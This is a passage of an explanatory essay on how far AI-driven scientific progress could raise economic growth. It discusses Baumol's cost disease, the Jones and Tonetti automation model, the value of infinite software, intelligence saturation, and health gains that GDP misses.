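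TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming shows how much time faster licensing could save. The company applied in March 2024 and got its construction permit two years later, five months ahead of the NRC's original schedule. It still expects to finish in 2030, three years later than the government first planned, and needs a separate operating licence, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). If the review had taken no time and construction had started at once, the reactor could have been ready about two years sooner.

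Money could be the next constraint. Ishyan Veluppillai, an analyst at the research firm Capstone, told Politico Pro (2026) that new reactors would need public financing to get past licensing. Private investors have reason to hesitate after one project cost more than two and a half times its budget.

AI could help with that problem more than with permission. Design and management caused the largest share of the extra cost in Forsyth and colleagues' model, and much of that work is drawing, scheduling and checking, which people do on computers. If AI had prevented every design and management mistake, the typical plant would have cost about $530 million less. It would still have taken 91 months to build, down from 98, because builders would still have had to wait for equipment.

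## If science speeds up, does the economy?

The economy probably speeds up too, but by less than the fastest fields, because people also spend money on things that new discoveries barely improve. Computers are an extreme example. In his San Francisco talk, Benjamin Jones estimated that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled.

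### Baumol's cost disease

A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, so corn has become very cheap. A restaurant meal takes about as much work as it did 50 years ago. But restaurants have to pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for more productive industries, so meals become more expensive relative to corn. People don't want extra corn in place of a meal out, so restaurants' share of spending grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

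The disease slows growth because the economy's growth rate is an average of the rates in its sectors, weighted by what people spend on each. If half of all spending goes to a sector whose productivity grows 6 per cent a year, and half to one where it grows 1 per cent, the average is 3.5 per cent. If the fast sector's share later falls to a tenth, the average drops to 1.5 per cent, although neither sector has slowed. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research on US data by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation had held back overall productivity growth.

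### The double bottleneck

Benjamin Jones combines this with his model of research and calls the result a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks limit progress within each research field, and the products that improve slowly limit the economy. AI would have to overcome bottlenecks in a large share of all fields before the economy as a whole could grow ten times faster.

The importance of the second bottleneck depends on the size of the speed-up. Suppose productivity grows 2 per cent a year everywhere, and AI then speeds up progress in half the economy. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between the two halves, which means people mostly go on wanting what both produce.

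| Growth in the fast half | Whole economy at first | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (twice as fast) | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 20% (ten times as fast) | 11.0% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Within 20 years, cost disease offsets most of the economic benefit of a tenfold acceleration in science, but little of the benefit of a doubling. If bottlenecks inside research already limit most fields to a doubling, cost disease will matter little for decades.

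A modest acceleration would still raise living standards a great deal in the long run. Jones calculates that if productivity grew 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's rather than about 15 times.

AI might also be unusually effective against cost disease. Earlier machines transformed farming and manufacturing but did much less for services, which now make up most of the economy. Jones points out that AI could apply to cognitive work such as medical diagnosis, legal work and driving, so productivity in services might grow faster too.

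Discoveries also have to spread before they raise productivity. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. One explanation is that new ideas have become harder to find, in which case AI systems that do research would help directly. The group also discusses another explanation, that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest. Extra discoveries would then help less, because many firms haven't adopted the old ones.

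### How much past growth came from automation?

The most detailed attempt to quantify this is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They treat the economy much as Benjamin Jones treats research, as a fixed list of complementary tasks that either people or machines can do. They set σ at 0.3.

They split productivity growth into two parts:

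productivity growth = people's improvement and other sources + machines' share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Productivity in US private business grew 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. People's improvement at given tasks, together with other sources, contributed at most about −0.1 points. Machines' share of income was 35 per cent, and they improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. Multiplying that share by the difference in improvement rates gives about 1.3 points, which accounts for all of the growth.

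Replacing a person with a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks already automated, but those tasks would have made up a shrinking share of the economy's costs.

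The weakest part of this work is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to establish which tasks firms had automated in each decade, but asked ChatGPT instead. By its estimate, the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If tasks were actually automated half as fast, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The minimum gap they reported across the industries they studied also changed between drafts, from 5 points in January to 3 in March.

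### What would infinite software be worth?

Spending on software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones said that infinite software would therefore make Americans only 2 per cent richer.

This follows from a short calculation. Call total output Y, the output of software S, and the output of everything else R. If σ is 0.5, they combine in the same way as the speeds in Amdahl's law:

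1/Y = a/S + b/R

In competitive markets, software's share of spending, s, equals the share of 1/Y that comes from a/S. If software becomes infinitely productive, a/S falls to zero and the rest of 1/Y doesn't change. So 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its old value, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.02, output rises by about 2%.

For other values of σ below 1, the factor becomes:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

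The table applies this formula to software and to larger parts of the economy.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +700% |

The well-known 2 per cent is thus the result for a σ of 0.5. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use elsewhere in the paper, infinite software adds less than 1 per cent. They estimate that all the work people could do remotely on a computer makes up roughly a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent. That matches a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same change would double GDP, so the result depends mostly on the choice of σ.

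The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, which is reasonable for a sector the size of software but not for a third of GDP. If AI did all the remote work, half of today's labour would be free for other work. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19 with σ at 0.3, even without new machines. Many would do their new jobs less well at first, so the true figure would start lower and rise as they retrained.

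### Can today's share measure a very large change?

The formula assumes that infinite software would do only the jobs software does now. The history of computers is a good test of this. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in US private business peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1, since a product that easily replaces others would have gained share as it got cheaper.

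But the share has fallen surprisingly little. Suppose computing became a thousand times cheaper after 2000, a much smaller change than Benjamin Jones's figure implies. If computers had kept doing only the jobs they did then, a σ of 0.5 would have cut their share to about 0.14 per cent. Some equipment in this category may have improved more slowly, but most of the difference probably arose because computers took on new work. Today's share therefore measures the value of perfecting today's software, and probably far understates the value of what people would do with unlimited software. Jones and Tonetti call these calculations "warm-up exercises", and let machines take on more tasks in their full model.

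Their model has no good way to represent the benefit of entirely new goods. Its list contains only tasks that people have always done, such as tilling soil, and it treats an invention as a new way to do one of them. If every task is essential, adding another to the list can reduce output. They tried a version with new products and say it gave many of the same predictions, but they left it for future research.

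A new good avoids an old weak link if it replaces the slow service altogether. For example, a pill that cures hepatitis C can spare a patient years of care from doctors and nurses. A better television doesn't replace a nursery teacher, so it leaves that weak link in place. This is a reason to expect more from medical research than from cheaper entertainment, even if AI boosts both equally.

### Two simulated futures

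To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. Automation raises output, part of which pays for research, and research produces more ideas. Because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates research.

In one of two simulations, machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

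| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so at that point the model no longer describes a real economy. The fast version also starts with growth at twice the usual rate, so it isn't a forecast from where the economy is now. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between. The numbers are still changing, and by May, Charles Jones's slides showed growth in the fast version reaching 13 per cent in 2040.

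Growth in the very long run depends on whether any tasks will always need people. If 5 per cent of tasks do, infinitely good machines at all the others raise output about 3.6-fold (with σ at 0.3). Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slower version, growth rates in these two cases would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

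Growth can also become explosive even if the last human tasks are automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which firms automate tasks by accumulating data. In the model, the share of tasks that people do declines ever more slowly, but growth still becomes explosive once the economy can also accumulate machines, while wages stagnate.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

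Coey argues that nothing in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI, and lists the assumptions that an AI optimist would change. In the model, new ideas improve machines according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model has only one stock of ideas, so AI can't improve itself separately from the rest of the economy. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Finally, it assumes that research will keep turning effort into ideas as it did in the past.

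The argument about directed research is only partly convincing. At any time in the past 50 years, anyone who found a way to build houses or teach children at a tenth of the cost would have made a fortune, yet construction and education have improved slowly, so a strong incentive isn't enough. But earlier inventors had no machine that could reason, and Coey may be right that their record is a poor guide to what research can now achieve.

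Self-improvement and digital workers would matter most for tasks that need only a computer. If AI took over all such work by 2030, the gains in the table above would come decades sooner than in the slow simulation. Much larger gains would require robots or some other replacement for physical work.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. He argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. He also points out that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

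McCluskey is right that their slow growth depends on human labour staying essential. But his evidence for robots by 2030 comes mostly from AI's progress on software and other cognitive tasks, and from some promising research on robot dexterity. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has been in development for more than 20 years since a US government competition in 2005. McCluskey also expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030, and σ matters for those as well. At 30 per cent growth, the economy doubles about every 2.6 years. Electricity generation would have to grow at a similar pace unless each unit of output needed much less energy, but America's newest reactors took 16 years from licence application to completion.

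### Does intelligence saturate?

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025), an AI expert and an economist, try to reduce the whole dispute to measurable quantities. They divide the economy into intelligence, which includes anything people can do remotely, and physical work, which includes teaching in a classroom and performing surgery. AI can replace people far more easily in the intelligence sector. If the two sectors are complements, extra intelligence eventually adds almost nothing to output, however fast AI grows, which they call saturation. If the sectors are substitutes, output can grow without limit.

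Schools are one of their examples. AI could write better teaching materials, but somebody still has to run the classroom, and American school districts that relied on remote lessons during the pandemic did significantly worse. Their evidence that very clever people aren't proportionately more successful is weaker, because it compares people with each other, not with machines that can work by the million.

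Saturation can also set in at a high level. Kording and Marinescu take their σ between the two sectors from a study of labour and capital in manufacturing, which Jones and Tonetti report as finding 0.5 to 0.7. If intelligence accounts for half of today's output, the formula above gives a ceiling of two to five times today's output, with no increase in physical work. Reaching that ceiling would be the largest economic change in living memory. The effect on wages is less certain. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks and workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise until they level off.

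Charles Jones thinks growth could explode, "but slowly". He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he disagrees with technologists largely about whether this takes five years or 30. He also allows for a "business as usual" scenario, since electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without moving US growth far from 2 per cent a year, and inventions of that size may be needed just to keep it there. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that the harms could come sooner than the benefits, because improving an economy means strengthening nearly all of its weak links, while an attacker needs to break only one.

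### Gains that GDP misses

GDP measures some of the benefits of science poorly. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz's argument that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality, saves time or produces things that markets price badly. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case, because anyone could read it for free. A cheap cure can reduce measured spending on health care while making people much better off.

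Health is probably the most important thing GDP leaves out. US policymakers often value a statistical life at around $10 million, and Charles Jones uses this figure to calculate that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year's GDP per head. He is arguing for spending on AI safety, but the calculation applies equally to medicine. If a $50 pill removed the same risk, only the $50 would count towards GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than anything AI does for economic growth.

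Longer life faces a double bottleneck, however. Benjamin Jones points out that people depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them. Suppose cancer causes a fifth of deaths at every age, and an adult's risk of dying doubles every eight years. Curing every cancer would cut the risk of dying by a fifth, to that of someone about 2.6 years younger, so people would live about 2.6 years longer. Adding decades would take similar success against heart disease, dementia and most other causes of death in old age.
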